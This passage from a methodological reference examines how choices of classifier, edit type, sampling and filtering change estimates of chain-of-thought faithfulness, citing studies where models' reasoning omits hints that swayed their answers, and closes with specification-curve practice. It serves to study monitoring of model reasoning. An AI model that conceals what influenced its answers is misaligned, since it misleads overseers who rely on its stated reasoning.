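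The original score is accurate for the small models as a measure of causal dependence. A model that answers A regardless of what it has written is not using its reasoning, so its *U* should be near 100%. That value is misleading only as evidence that the model had worked out an answer beforehand and then justified it. The normalised score instead measures how much a model agrees with itself beyond what its preference for certain answer letters would produce. So I would not put the two scores on one specification curve as rival estimates of the same thing.

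Bentham and colleagues report that the finding that larger models depend less on their reasoning did hold for Llama 2 under both scores, but their results vary by task. Between the 7-billion and 70-billion models, the original score rose on five tasks and fell on AQuA, MMLU and TruthfulQA. Those three were the only tasks where reasoning made the 70-billion model more accurate, which fits the narrower claim that larger models depend less on written steps where they don't need them. The FLAN-T5 results deserve little weight because the published ARC Easy figures for three sizes, from 77 million to 11.3 billion parameters, are identical to two decimal places, which suggests an error.

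### Changing the classifier

Young's three classifiers gave different overall acknowledgment rates for the same chains of thought, and the choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models when Young used the phrase-searching program backed by a panel of language models (98.9%), but seventh with the Claude judge (68.3%). OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

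The effect of the classifier also depended on the hint. Sycophancy hints attribute an answer to someone such as a professor, and consistency hints present it as the model's own earlier answer. Metadata hints put the answer in data attached to the question, grader hints reveal it through the test's marking, and unethical hints present it as improperly obtained. The last two columns show the number of chains in which only one of the two classifiers found an acknowledgment.

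| Hint | Program and panel (%) | Claude judge (%) | Program and panel only | Claude judge only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 97.3 | 53.9 | 883 | 2 |
| Unethical | 88.4 | 79.4 | 432 | 141 |
| Grader | 80.6 | 77.7 | 313 | 230 |
| Consistency | 68.6 | 35.5 | 267 | 52 |
| Metadata | 60.4 | 69.9 | 151 | 297 |

For sycophancy hints, the classifiers applied different standards. The Claude judge rejected 883 chains that the program and panel had accepted, and accepted almost none that they had rejected. In a typical case Young describes, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that its own careful analysis also leads to B. The program counts this as a mention of the hint, but the judge rejects it because the model doesn't say that the hint was a reason for its answer. The looser standard is enough to flag that a hint was present. The stricter one is better for deciding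 whether the stated reasons are accurate, because the model had switched to the hinted answer in every chain in the dataset, which makes its claim of independent analysis doubtful.

For grader hints, by contrast, the two rates are only 2.9 points apart, but the classifiers disagreed about 543 of 2,829 chains (19%), in both directions, so the disagreements mostly cancelled out. A difference in strictness cannot explain disagreements in both directions, so at least one classifier must be making mistakes or applying its standard unevenly. Without human labels, Young could not establish which.

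Young's published figures are also inconsistent. For the phrase-searching program on its own, the rates broken down by hint average 81.9% when weighted by the number of chains, but the reported overall rate is 74.4%. The breakdown by model does give about 74.4%. Adding the panel raised the rate by about eight points if the breakdown by model is right, but by less than one point if the breakdown by hint is right. The figures for the other two classifiers agree with their totals.

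The choice of classifier affected the conclusions of *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the study that produced these chains. It reported that acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and that sycophancy hints were among the least often acknowledged. Both results match the Claude judge's figures. If the study had used the program and panel instead, the range would have been 37.1% to 98.9%, and sycophancy hints would have been the most often acknowledged of the five in the table. A keyword search in the same study found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their answer text. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised, but they may simply leave it out because the answer is shorter. Either way, researchers need to specify which text they are scoring before they compare rates.

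### Rescoring reasoning that omits a hint

Zaman and Srivastava changed the whole test. They took chains of thought that a hint test had labelled unfaithful and tested them for causal dependence in two ways. One test replaced the chain with three dots. The other unlearned its steps one at a time and used the hard score of Tutek and colleagues. The table shows their results for two small models with the professor hint.

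| Model and questions | No mention of hint, among swayed answers | Answer changed with dots | Answer changed after unlearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, OpenBookQA | 54 of 54 | 16 of 54 (30%) | 32 of 34 (94%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, StrategyQA | 68 of 72 | 12 of 68 (18%) | 47 of 56 (84%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC Easy | 158 of 161 | 61 of 158 (39%) | 54 of 83 (65%) |
| Gemma-3-4B, OpenBookQA | 233 of 292 | 34 of 233 (15%) | 25 of 191 (13%) |
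| Gemma-3-4B, StrategyQA | 83 of 102 | 0 of 83 | 0 of 83 |
| Gemma-3-4B, ARC Easy | 1,181 of 1,427 | 531 of 1,181 (45%) | 239 of 711 (34%) |

In the first row, the share of chains that count as faithful is 0%, 30% or 94%, depending on the test. Each test measures something different. The hint test checks whether the text reports an influence, the dots test checks whether the model needs the text, and the unlearning test checks whether the model relies internally on a step's content.

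The two causal tests also tend to count different chains as faithful. The unlearning test includes a chain only if the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it usually leaves out chains whose answers change when dots replace them. On OpenBookQA, it excluded 20 of Llama's 54 chains, and the dots changed 16 answers. On StrategyQA, it excluded 12 chains, and the dots changed 12 answers. The last two columns therefore cannot confirm or contradict each other.

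The unlearning rates may also be high because the model didn't hold its answers firmly. If one sentence about a professor made it switch answers, almost any disturbance might switch it again. The checks on accidental changes used other questions, where the model may have been more certain. Unlearning sentences from unrelated reasoning, then asking the same hinted questions, would show how much of the 94% comes from the content of the steps.

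The result of the dots test depended heavily on whether unusable chains were counted. After a hint, Llama-3-8B often wrote nothing or only repeated end-of-text markers. With metadata hints on ARC Easy, Zaman and Srivastava had 1,123 chains that didn't mention the hint but could use only 109. The dots changed the answer for 66 of those 109 chains, or 61%. If the other 1,014 count as cases where reasoning did not drive the answer, which is reasonable for an empty chain, the figure falls to 6% of all 1,123 answers that the hint swayed.

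### Sampling more explanations

A model that fails to mention a hint once might mention it on another attempt. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint, a measure they call faithful@*k*. If *n* of the samples switch to the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint, the estimate for one question is

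1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. They then averaged over questions. Suppose 40 samples switch and 4 of them mention the hint. With *k* = 1 the estimate is 10%, and with *k* = 16 it is 88%, although the model's behaviour is the same.

With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B's average rose to nearly 90% at *k* = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50%. Metadata hints and black squares marking the suggested option produced little increase in any of the three. Among larger models, Qwen-3-32B improved with all three hints, but Llama-3.3-70B improved mainly with the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava take the increases as evidence that many chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. They argue that if mentions occurred at random, the curves for different hints would grow in similar ways.

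That argument is weak, because random mentions with different base rates would be enough to produce one steep curve and one flat one. In the original test on ARC Easy, Gemma mentioned the professor in 17% of swayed answers and the metadata in 0.4%. If each new chain independently had the same chance of a mention, the probability of at least one mention in 16 chains would be 95% for the professor and 7% for the metadata.

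Errors by the language model that judged mentions also accumulate as *k* grows. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge, gpt-oss-20b, against human labels on 100 chains. Their reported error rates imply that people found 16 mentions, while gpt-oss-20b flagged 14, of which 5 were real. GPT-4o flagged 5, of which 4 were real. The gpt-oss-20b total was close to the human total only because its 9 false positives, from the 84 chains without a mention, nearly offset the 11 mentions it missed. If such false positives were independent between samples, 16 chains without any mention would still produce at least one 84% of the time. The small Llama models' lower scores show that false positives cannot have been that frequent everywhere, but false positives could account for much of Gemma's increase. The researchers' check on chains without hint words covered the dots and unlearning tests, not this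 one.

The relevant value of *k* depends on how the explanations are used. A person who reads one explanation needs the result for *k* = 1, while a monitoring system that can resample a suspicious answer 16 times could use the higher figure if its judge is accurate enough.

### Two measures of necessity

A reversal is more worrying when two measures are supposed to capture the same property. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on graduate-level science questions where a hint had changed the answer. They used two measures of whether each model needed its chain of thought. For the first, they blocked the model's access to the chain while it answered, and calculated how far its answer probabilities diverged from those it gave with access. For the second, they used gradients to calculate how strongly the answer responds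 to tiny changes in the internal representation of each word, and took the chain's share of that sensitivity.

Qwen depended more on its reasoning than DeepSeek by the gradient measure, but less by the blocking measure. Both differences were statistically significant, so collecting more data would probably not remove the conflict. Jia and colleagues decided that the blocking measure was unreliable because Qwen acknowledged the hint more often than DeepSeek (89.4% vs. 54.3%), and they expected the model that acknowledged it more often to depend more on its reasoning. But Zaman and Srivastava's results give reason to doubt that acknowledgment and causal dependence go together, so acknowledgment is a poor basis for choosing between the two measures.

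The measures may instead conflict because they test different things. Blocking removes the chain, as truncation does, while gradients measure how strongly the model responds to small changes in it. A model that doesn't need its reasoning may still respond strongly when that reasoning changes. "Necessity" is a better name for what blocking measures, and "sensitivity" for what the gradients measure.

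### Four edits that agreed

Changing the method does not always change the result. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, altered single steps in mathematical reasoning by five models and left the rest of each chain in place. They tried four edits:

- deleting the step;
- replacing it with "Let me think..." and enough dots to match its length;
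- having another language model paraphrase it;
- replacing the model's internal activations for the step with their average across ten unrelated contexts.

The outcomes of the different edits were highly correlated for every model and dataset, although the researchers give no figure for the correlation. This is limited evidence that the type of edit is unimportant, because the agreement came mainly from the vast majority of cases, in which no edit had a meaningful effect on whether the model reached the right answer. The chains averaged between 68 and 191 steps, depending on the model and dataset, so a model could usually recover a missing step from the others. The outcome measure, the share of correct answers in five samples, was also coarse. If an edit lowered the chance of a correct answer from 100% to 90%, all five samples would still be correct 59% of the time.

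Nikankin and colleagues then used a finer measure, the distance between the model's activations at later steps before and after the edit. The four edits again gave correlated results, though deletion and filler generally caused larger disturbances than the other two. The correlation with paraphrasing is a reason for caution, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning of a step and so serves as a negative control. If the steps that cause a large disturbance when deleted also do so when reworded, the measure is probably picking up something besides the loss of their meaning, such as how much the later text refers back to their exact words.

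The same study provides better evidence of robustness, with one clear exception. The researchers looked for the smallest set of steps that still led to the right answer in at least four of five samples, without making the text too improbable. They removed steps in order of estimated importance and kept each removal that left the result intact. Three ways of estimating importance from gradients gave sets of similar size, as did three of the four limits they tried on how improbable the text could be. But the sets were much larger when Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the steps by reading them. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on one dataset, the final set contained 27% of the steps with gradient ranking, 29% with a random order and 41% with Gemini's ranking.

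The options here share an estimand, and one of them is worse. The aim was to find the shortest sufficient set of steps, so finding one with 27% of the steps shows that a set with 41% is larger than necessary. Gemini's ranking did worse than a random order for all five models on both datasets, so a researcher should drop it from the multiverse instead of reporting that the share of important steps ranges from 27% to 41%.

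### Partial multiverses

All of these studies are partial multiverses, because each varies one or a few choices and holds the others fixed, or checks alternatives one at a time from a single starting point. With three choices of three options each, checking one at a time covers 7 of the 27 possible specifications. The other 20 matter if the effect of one choice depends on another, as it did in Young's data. A researcher who had compared the Claude judge with the program and panel only on grader hints would have found a gap of 2.9 points and might have concluded that the classifier hardly mattered. The gap was 43.4 points on sycophancy hints and had the opposite sign on metadata hints.

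I know of no full specification curve for tests that cut, edit or resample written reasoning, though I could easily have missed a study that used another name for the method. Young knew of no earlier study that had systematically applied several classifiers to the same faithfulness dataset, even though researchers can easily swap classifiers when the text is already stored.

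## Choosing the claim and the set of defensible tests

"The reasoning drives the answer" can mean several things, and researchers have to choose one meaning before they can tell which tests belong on the same specification curve. In the pens example, truncation tests whether the model needed its written lines to reach £6, and changing £8 to £9 tests whether it follows them. Resampling tests a third claim, that the model might have ended with a different answer if it had happened to write a different second line.

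### An estimand for one claim

Suppose the claim is that the answer depends on which steps the model happens to write. An estimand that fits this claim is the chance that the answer changes after an on-policy replacement of a randomly chosen step, minus the chance that it changes in control runs from the same point, averaged over questions. In symbols,

Δ = (1/*n*) Σ [*P*(*E* ≠ *a*) − *P*(*C* ≠ *a*)].

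The sum is over *n* questions. For each question, *a* is the answer at the end of the original chain, *E* is the answer after the replacement, and *C* is the answer in a control run. In both the replacement and control runs, the model continues reasoning after the chosen step before it answers.

To score the second line about the pens, researchers would keep the first two lines and have the model finish the problem 100 times. If 4 of these control runs end in something other than £6, the answer changes 4% of the time without any edit. They would then return to the end of the first line and have the model write a new second line, discarding versions that only reword the original. One replacement might be "a quarter off £2 leaves £1.50 for each group". If 10 of 100 runs with such replacements end in a different answer, the second line scores 10 − 4 = 6 percentage points. They would score the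 other lines the same way, average the line scores to get a score for the question, and then average the question scores.

The replacement in this example is a correct step on another route to £6, so the answer usually stays the same. A low Δ therefore means that the answer rarely depends on which plausible step the model writes, though the model may still use every line it writes.

The control runs account for answers that change by chance. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes a similar subtraction in a hint test. It takes the share of runs in which the model gives the hinted answer when shown the hint and subtracts the share when not shown it. Without the subtraction, models' tendency to favour early options would count as an effect of the hint.

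Control runs don't remove the disruption that an unnatural edit causes. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested a model that reasons before it decides whether to act or abstain. Cutting off the second half of the reasoning changed 27.7% of its decisions, and replacing all of the reasoning with neutral filler changed 40.3%. The paper concludes that much of the raw rate comes from disrupting the format, but the filler may have changed more decisions partly because it removed more content. On-policy replacements largely avoid this disruption because the edited and control chains are both text that the model could have written.

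When the step is chosen at random, Δ is an average over all steps. If one step in twenty matters, and replacing it always changes the answer, Δ is 5 points. Macar and colleagues began their comparison of inserted sentences with the five most important positions in each chain. That choice suits a claim about the most influential steps but would overstate the effect of a typical step.

The estimand also includes how researchers average the scores. Suppose one question has a chain of 4 steps that average 5 points, and another has a chain of 40 steps that average 1 point. Averaging over questions gives 3 points, while averaging over all 44 steps gives 1.4, because the long chain then counts ten times as much as the short one.

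Δ can also hide effects that cancel. If the model rarely gives the original answer, a control run may change it more often than an edit does, which makes that step's score negative. Positive and negative scores can then average to zero across steps. A researcher who wants to count both kinds of effect as dependence needs a measure that cannot go below zero, such as the divergence Macar and colleagues use, and that measure needs its own specification curve.

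### Equivalent, not equivalent or uncertain

Once they have an estimand, researchers can judge whether two options are interchangeable ways of estimating it. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Guide to the Multiverse*, sort decisions into three types:

- **Equivalent (Type E):** there is good reason to expect the options to give practically the same answer, so the choice between them is arbitrary.
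- **Not equivalent (Type N):** one option is better than the others for the purpose, or the options estimate different things.
- **Uncertain (Type U):** researchers cannot tell whether the options are equivalent, or they suspect a difference but don't know which option is better.

Only equivalent options belong in the same multiverse. For a Type N decision, researchers should use the better option, or run separate analyses if they are interested in both quantities. For a Type U decision, they should analyse the options separately and treat the comparison as exploratory.

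This standard is stricter than asking whether each option is defensible. Short and colleagues give the example of a task in which people detect a signal. Researchers can score it by the proportion of correct responses or by a sensitivity index that corrects for a tendency to say yes. Reviewers would accept either score, but the two are not interchangeable because they measure different constructs.

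Del Giudice and Gangestad describe three sources of non-equivalence. Measurement non-equivalence arises when one option measures the same thing less accurately than another. They cite a study of adolescents' well-being that used more than 15,000 shortened versions of its questionnaires, including single items. One full 25-item scale had a reliability of about 0.80, but a single item from it would have a reliability of about 0.14. Such noisy measures make any association look weaker. Language models that judge reasoning also differ in accuracy, so researchers who have human labels should use only the most accurate judge instead of including every judge in the curve.

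Effect non-equivalence arises when the options estimate different effects. For example, if inflammation causes depression partly by causing pain, an analysis that adjusts for pain estimates only the direct effect, while one that does not estimates the total effect. Similarly, in a test of reasoning, if the model rewrites everything after an edited step, the test measures the step's total effect, including its effect through later steps. If researchers keep the later steps, as Li and colleagues did in their step swaps, the test measures only what the step adds to the text that follows it.

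Power or precision non-equivalence arises when options estimate the same effect with different amounts of noise. If the true rate of changed answers is 30%, an estimate from 10 runs has a standard error of 14.5 points, and one from 100 runs has a standard error of 4.6 points. Putting both on a specification curve would widen the curve without showing how the choice of method affects the result.

A few mistakes in this sorting can fill a multiverse with unjustified specifications. Five choices with two options each give 2⁵ = 32 specifications. If only one option per choice is justified, only 1 of the 32 specifications (about 3%) is justified. With three options per choice, it is 1 in 243, or about 0.4%. Suppose the justified specification among the 32 gives an effect of 20 points and the other 31 average 2 points. The mean of the multiverse is then 2.6 points, and a reader would probably conclude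 there was hardly any effect.

Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated the problem by simulating data for 300 people, with a true direct effect of inflammation on depression of 0.20. They first combined 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of adjustment variables and 4 outlier rules, which made 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates were statistically significant. They then sorted the choices and kept two equivalent measures and three equivalent outlier rules.

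It was still uncertain whether to adjust for fatigue. Adjusting for it distorts the estimate if inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, but is necessary for estimating the direct effect if fatigue lies on the path from inflammation to depression. Which was true could not be determined from the data, so each case had a separate multiverse of six specifications. Without the adjustment, which was correct for these data, all six estimates were between 0.14 and 0.16 and statistically significant. With it, they were between −0.04 and 0.01.

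Del Giudice and Gangestad generated the data, so they knew which set was right. A researcher with real data would have two sets of results that disagree, but would also know to investigate the role of fatigue, which is more useful than having a median near zero.

In *Many analyses*, tpmorris lists three requirements for a sensitivity analysis. It must target the same estimand, be able to give a different answer, and leave real doubt about which answer to trust if they differ. Truncation and inserted mistakes fail the first requirement if they are in the same specification curve. Varying the constant by which Ye and colleagues divide their logits fails the second. Using Gemini's ranking of steps fails the third, because that ranking did worse than a random order.

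### Sorting the choices in tests of reasoning

The table sorts choices researchers often face into the three types. The classifications assume that the aim is to estimate one well-defined quantity, and a different claim could change some of them.

| Choice | Type | Reason | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording of the request for an answer | Nearly equivalent | Each wording follows the same reasoning and has the same purpose | Same curve |
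| Handling of unreadable answers | Nearly equivalent if they are rare | The rules differ only for the few runs without a readable answer | Same curve |
| Comparing answers by exact text or by value | Not equivalent | Exact matching counts "£6" and "£6.00" as different answers | Compare by value |
| Number of runs per step | Not equivalent | More runs estimate the same quantity more precisely | Use as many as the budget allows |
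| Truncation or inserted mistakes | Not equivalent | Truncation shows whether the model needs the text; mistakes show whether it follows the text | Separate curves |
| Hint mention or causal dependence | Not equivalent | Reasoning can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint | Separate curves |
| On-policy or off-policy edits | Not equivalent | On-policy edits show the effect of steps the model might have written; off-policy edits show its response to unfamiliar text | Separate curves |
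| Rewriting or keeping later steps | Not equivalent | Keeping them blocks the effect that a step has through later steps | Separate curves |
| Sentences or paragraphs as steps | Uncertain | Replacing a paragraph is a larger edit, but it may also capture a complete thought better | Separate sets |
| Temperature | Uncertain | It affects both chance variation and the steps a model is likely to write | Separate sets |
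| Only questions where a hint worked | Not equivalent | It changes the population of questions | Separate curve with a narrower claim |
| Only questions with the same answer with and without reasoning | Not equivalent | It removes the questions where reasoning changed the answer | Separate curve with a narrower claim |

The wording of the answer request is close to arbitrary because there is no theoretical reason to prefer "The answer is" to "So the final answer is". Researchers can check this by adding each wording to the end of unedited chains of thought. If one wording often produces an answer that differs from the original, it is a worse measure and they should drop it.

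Researchers can also prevent unreadable answers. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) added "Final answer (a single letter):" after a model's existing reasoning and restricted the model's output to one of the permitted letters. This made every answer readable, but the paper notes that forcing a choice is a new request and may not recover the answer the model had reached. Researchers who use this method should apply it to both edited and control runs.

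If some answers are unreadable, researchers need a rule for counting them, and the choice of rule can change the estimated effect. Suppose 3% of edited runs and 1% of control runs are unreadable. Counting all of these as changed answers gives an effect 2 percentage points higher than counting them all as unchanged. If 30% of edited runs are unreadable and the control rate stays at 1%, the gap grows to 29 points. Researchers should then find out why the edit makes answers unreadable before they estimate anything.

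Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports a test at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token. The researchers removed one earlier step at a time and checked whether the model then wrote a later step with a different meaning. Sampling noise could not affect the result, which is an advantage when each test uses only one run.

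Tests at temperature 0 and temperature 1 measure different things. Suppose a model must choose between two single-token answers, and an edit lowers the probability of its original answer from 55% to 45%. At temperature 0 the answer changes. At temperature 1, where the model picks tokens according to their probabilities, the chance of a different answer rises by only 10 points. If the edit instead lowers the probability from 95% to 55%, the answer at temperature 0 stays the same, but the chance of a different answer at temperature 1 rises by 40 points.

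Temperature 0 is also unsuitable for estimating Δ, because the model would write the same step every time, leaving no different on-policy replacement. The choice between moderate settings, such as the 0.7 that Macar and colleagues used and the 0.8 that Lanham and colleagues used, is harder to classify. The difference may not matter, but a small change in temperature could affect some models more than others. If people use a model at a known temperature, researchers should make that setting part of the claim.

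### Filters that change the questions

Researchers often restrict their sample for a good reason. To study reasoning that conceals a hint, Macar and colleagues gave a model each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 points. Questions that the hint didn't affect would have been useless for this purpose, but the results describe only questions on which hints work. For their study of job applicants, they selected eight prompts on which the model's decisions varied, with an average of 46% yes. The sentences that influenced those decisions might have little effect on an application that the model nearly always accepts.

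Filtering questions can change the result a lot even when every estimate is correct. Suppose a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning on 70% of questions, where Δ is 2 points, and different answers on the other 30%, where Δ is 20 points. Over all questions, Δ is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4 points, but a researcher who keeps only the questions with matching answers, as unlearning tests do, would get 2 points. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (Prallon, 2026) makes the same point about economics, where checks on slightly different samples can have different estimands. It proposes a "robustness radius" that measures how far the checks' estimands are from the main analysis's estimand, so that researchers do not have to assume they are equal.

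Questions can also pass a filter by chance. If a model picks the hinted answer 30% of the time whether or not it sees the hint, two sets of 100 runs will differ by more than 10 points in the expected direction about 6% of the time. Using the same runs to measure the hint's effect on those questions would exaggerate it. Researchers can avoid this by selecting questions with one set of runs and measuring the effect with another.

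A filter that depends on what happens after the edit is riskier because it can make the edited and control runs incomparable. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) describes an experiment that assigned models to reason at different lengths. The preregistered analysis used the number of steps each model wrote as the predictor. But a model may write more steps because it is working carefully or because it is struggling, so the count reflects the difficulty of the attempt as well as the assigned length. In this analysis, longer reasoning appeared to help in some conditions, the opposite of the main finding. The contradiction disappeared when the researchers used only the variation in step count that came from the assigned lengths. They amended the preregistration to make assigned length the main predictor. The original analysis also gave unstable results when they changed how they counted steps.

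Keeping only the edited runs in which a deleted idea never returns carries the same risk. So does dropping unreadable answers if the edit causes them.

### When a mixture of claims is useful

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, object that if the analyses in a multiverse have different estimands, it is unclear what the variation between them reveals. *E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* (2026) gives the example of men's and women's salaries, where the overall difference partly reflects the jobs they hold, but the difference between those with the same job and education does not. A summary that pools these two differences has no natural interpretation. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) requires specifications to share a target before they are compared.

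Rohrer and colleagues cite a 2025 letter in which the sociologist Katrin Auspurg reanalysed a large multiverse study of political science by Michael Ganslmeier and Tim Vlandas. Many of the original models were no longer justified once she had chosen a clear estimand, and those models had produced much of the variation. Her department's announcement, *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (Quantitative Social Research, 2025), also warns against mechanically combining options and then selecting models by fit.

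In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) respond that researchers disagree about which models are justified, so narrowing the set in advance may assume away the uncertainty that the analysis is supposed to measure. They add that more than 65% of the coefficients in Auspurg's smaller set were statistically insignificant, and conclude that the finding is fragile even there. Their point about disagreement is strong, because nobody can sort choices without making judgements that others may reject. The 65% figure is weaker evidence because it does not show that the models disagree. If the data are noisy, many similar estimates of a small effect can all be insignificant.

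In the invented example of edited steps at the start of this reference, the four estimates ranged from 10 to 34 percentage points, so the size of the effect looked very uncertain. Plotting off-policy edits (10 and 14 points) and on-policy edits (30 and 34 points) on separate curves reduces each range to 4 points. The results then support the fairly precise statements that unfamiliar text changes the answer about 12 percentage points more often than chance does, and that text the model might have written does so about 32 points more often.

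Mixing estimands can still be useful for criticism. Rohrer and colleagues argue that if researchers could plausibly have tried different estimands, perhaps without realising it, the choice of estimand is another way to reach different conclusions. A multiverse that includes all of these estimands can show how much the conclusions vary with that choice. For example, Zaman and Srivastava's three tests gave rates of 0%, 30% and 94% for one model, so a researcher who reports a rate of "faithfulness" without defining it could have reported a very different one.

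Researchers who want to make that criticism can show all the estimates in one display if they label each estimand. They should not report an average, or the share of estimates above some threshold, because neither would estimate anything. For a claim about a model, they need a separate curve for each estimand.

### Registering the set in advance

Two careful teams can sort the same choices differently. Rohrer and colleagues describe a specification curve analysis of three datasets which concluded that any association between adolescents' well-being and their use of digital technology is small. Another team ran a specification curve on the same datasets and found a substantial negative association for girls who use social media. The second claim is narrower, so they could both be true. But if a team settles on its claim and options after seeing the results, readers cannot tell whether the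 results influenced how it sorted the choices.

Registering the set in advance means publishing a dated plan before running the main tests. Short and colleagues argue that a multiverse analysis still needs this, because researchers can leave out unfavourable specifications just as they can leave out unfavourable analyses. They recommend registering the options, the reasons for including or excluding them, and the plan for analysing the results.

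An earlier example had three places to cut, two kinds of replacement text, three answer requests and two scoring rules, which made 36 specifications. If the estimand is Δ, the places to cut no longer count as separate specifications, because Δ averages over randomly chosen steps. On-policy and off-policy replacements go on separate curves. If the scoring rules differ only in how they treat rare unreadable answers, the on-policy curve has 3 × 2 = 6 specifications. Testing a second temperature would add another set of six. The plan should record all of this, along with the model version, the questions, any filters and the number of runs.

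Software can help with the records. Short, Inceler and colleagues (2025), in *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses*, present a free web application called SMART, which takes researchers through the following steps:

1. List every choice and option within the chosen scope, including options that may turn out to be indefensible.
2. Mark each option as defensible or not, and give reasons.
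3. Build the combinations by hand, or generate all of them and delete those that make no sense.
4. Check how often each option appears, in case one is over-represented by accident.
5. If the multiverse should contain only equivalent specifications, set a criterion and a threshold for equivalence, then test each specification on simulated data or part of the sample.

The record from the first two steps lets readers see whether the researchers rejected an option or never thought of it. The application suits multiverses of up to about a hundred specifications, which is enough for most tests that require new model runs. For the equivalence check, researchers must use a criterion other than the effect they want to estimate. If they kept only the specifications that gave similar values of Δ, the curve would look robust even if the result were not. They could instead require each answer request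 to reproduce the original answer on at least 98% of unedited chains, and check this on questions left out of the main test.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows how registration can change what researchers report. The researchers studied a model that controls a simulated robot and writes a short chain of reasoning before each group of movements. They corrupted the instruction by changing the objects it named, for example from "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". In one condition, the model reasoned from the corrupted instruction. In the other, the researchers kept the corrupted instruction but replaced the model's reasoning with what it would have written after the correct one.

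They registered the hypothesis that the reasoning, rather than the instruction, determines which object the robot acts on. They planned one significance test comparing success in the two conditions over ten tasks. They also predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of its normal rate, and specified how they would interpret values outside that range. Success was 97.3% with the correct instruction, 11.5% with the corrupted instruction alone, and 59.3% with the corrupted instruction plus correct reasoning. The reasoning recovered 47.8 points, and the planned test was significant. But success was still 38.0 points below normal, so they reported the hypothesis as falsified under their own rule. Without the registered range, they could have presented the 47.8-point recovery as a complete success.

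The plan also limited what they could do with weaker evidence. Before running the new condition, they calculated that another comparison had only a 39% chance of detecting the expected effect, so they planned to report it without a significance test. They withdrew another analysis before computing it, after finding that its main measure hardly varied within most groups of tasks. They dated their amendments and left the earlier text in place so readers can follow the changes.

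Registration did not make up for a missing control. Trinh and colleagues inserted the correct reasoning by a different technical route from the one the model normally uses. They checked the effect of that route at only one moment of one task, and they acknowledge that they did not measure its effect on success. A control condition that reinserted the model's own reasoning by this route throughout each task would have measured that effect. The 47.8-point recovery is probably too large for the route alone to explain, but a smaller recovery would have been hard to interpret.

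## Running the tests and drawing the curve

After registering a set of specifications, researchers produce and display the estimates. A good display lets readers see how much the estimates vary and which choices go with high or low ones. The hurricane analysis by Simonsohn and colleagues is a good example for learning to read one.

### Reading the hurricane curve

The original study started from 94 hurricanes, excluded the two deadliest, Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416), and had nine people rate how feminine each name was. It then fitted a model in which the femininity of a name could matter more for more destructive storms. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five choices in this analysis that had equally reasonable alternatives.

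| Choice | Original option | Alternatives | Options in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which storms to analyse | Exclude the two deadliest | Exclude one or none of these; also exclude up to three of the most damaging | 12 |
| How to measure femininity | Ratings from 1 to 11 | Male or female | 2 |
| What to adjust for | Damage in dollars | Logarithm of damage; two ways of adjusting for the year | 6 |
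| Regression model | Negative binomial, a model for counts | Ordinary regression on the logarithm of deaths plus one | 2 |
| Form of the effect | Depends on damage and air pressure | Depends on other features of the storm, or is the same for all storms | 6 |

Multiplying the last column gives 12 × 2 × 6 × 2 × 6 = 1,728 specifications. The 12 ways of excluding storms combine three rules for the deadliest storms with four for the most damaging. Krähmer and Young list these as two separate choices. The supplement to the 2015 paper lists only six of the 12 combinations, which would give 864 specifications. This kind of confusion is one reason to include a table of all choices and options in every multiverse analysis, as Linde, Sun and Chan (2026) recommend in *IPMAN*.

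The top panel of a specification curve has one dot for each specification. Here the height of a dot is the estimated number of additional deaths when a hurricane has a feminine name instead of a masculine one. The dots rise from about one fewer death on the left to 12 additional deaths on the right, with a median of 1.63 additional deaths. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 are positive but only 37 are statistically significant. The original estimate is one of those 37 and lies near the right end.

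The bottom panel is a grid with one row for each option. The column of marks below each dot shows which options produced that estimate. If the marks for one option cluster on the left and those for its alternative cluster on the right, that choice shifts the estimate. If both rows look evenly filled, the choice makes little difference. In the hurricane data, the treatment of extreme storms and the regression model shifted the estimates most, while the measure of femininity had little effect.

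Combinations of options are harder to spot. Simonsohn and colleagues noticed that negative estimates came from an unusual mixture of options, including ordinary regression, the logarithm of damage and no adjustment for the year. Linde and colleagues examined a smaller version with 144 specifications, leaving out the choice of storms. They used a program that repeatedly splits the estimates by whichever option best separates high from low. The only combination that consistently gave negative estimates was those three options plus the male-or-female measure. It covers 6 of the 144 specifications, and a reader would have to compare four rows of the grid at once to find it.

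The curve also helped with a dispute over the original paper. The journal had published four critical letters, which argued about which storms to include and how to treat damage. Simonsohn and colleagues showed that readers did not need to settle those arguments, because even with the original storms and treatment of damage, changing almost any other choice made the result statistically insignificant.

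### Separating new runs from rescoring

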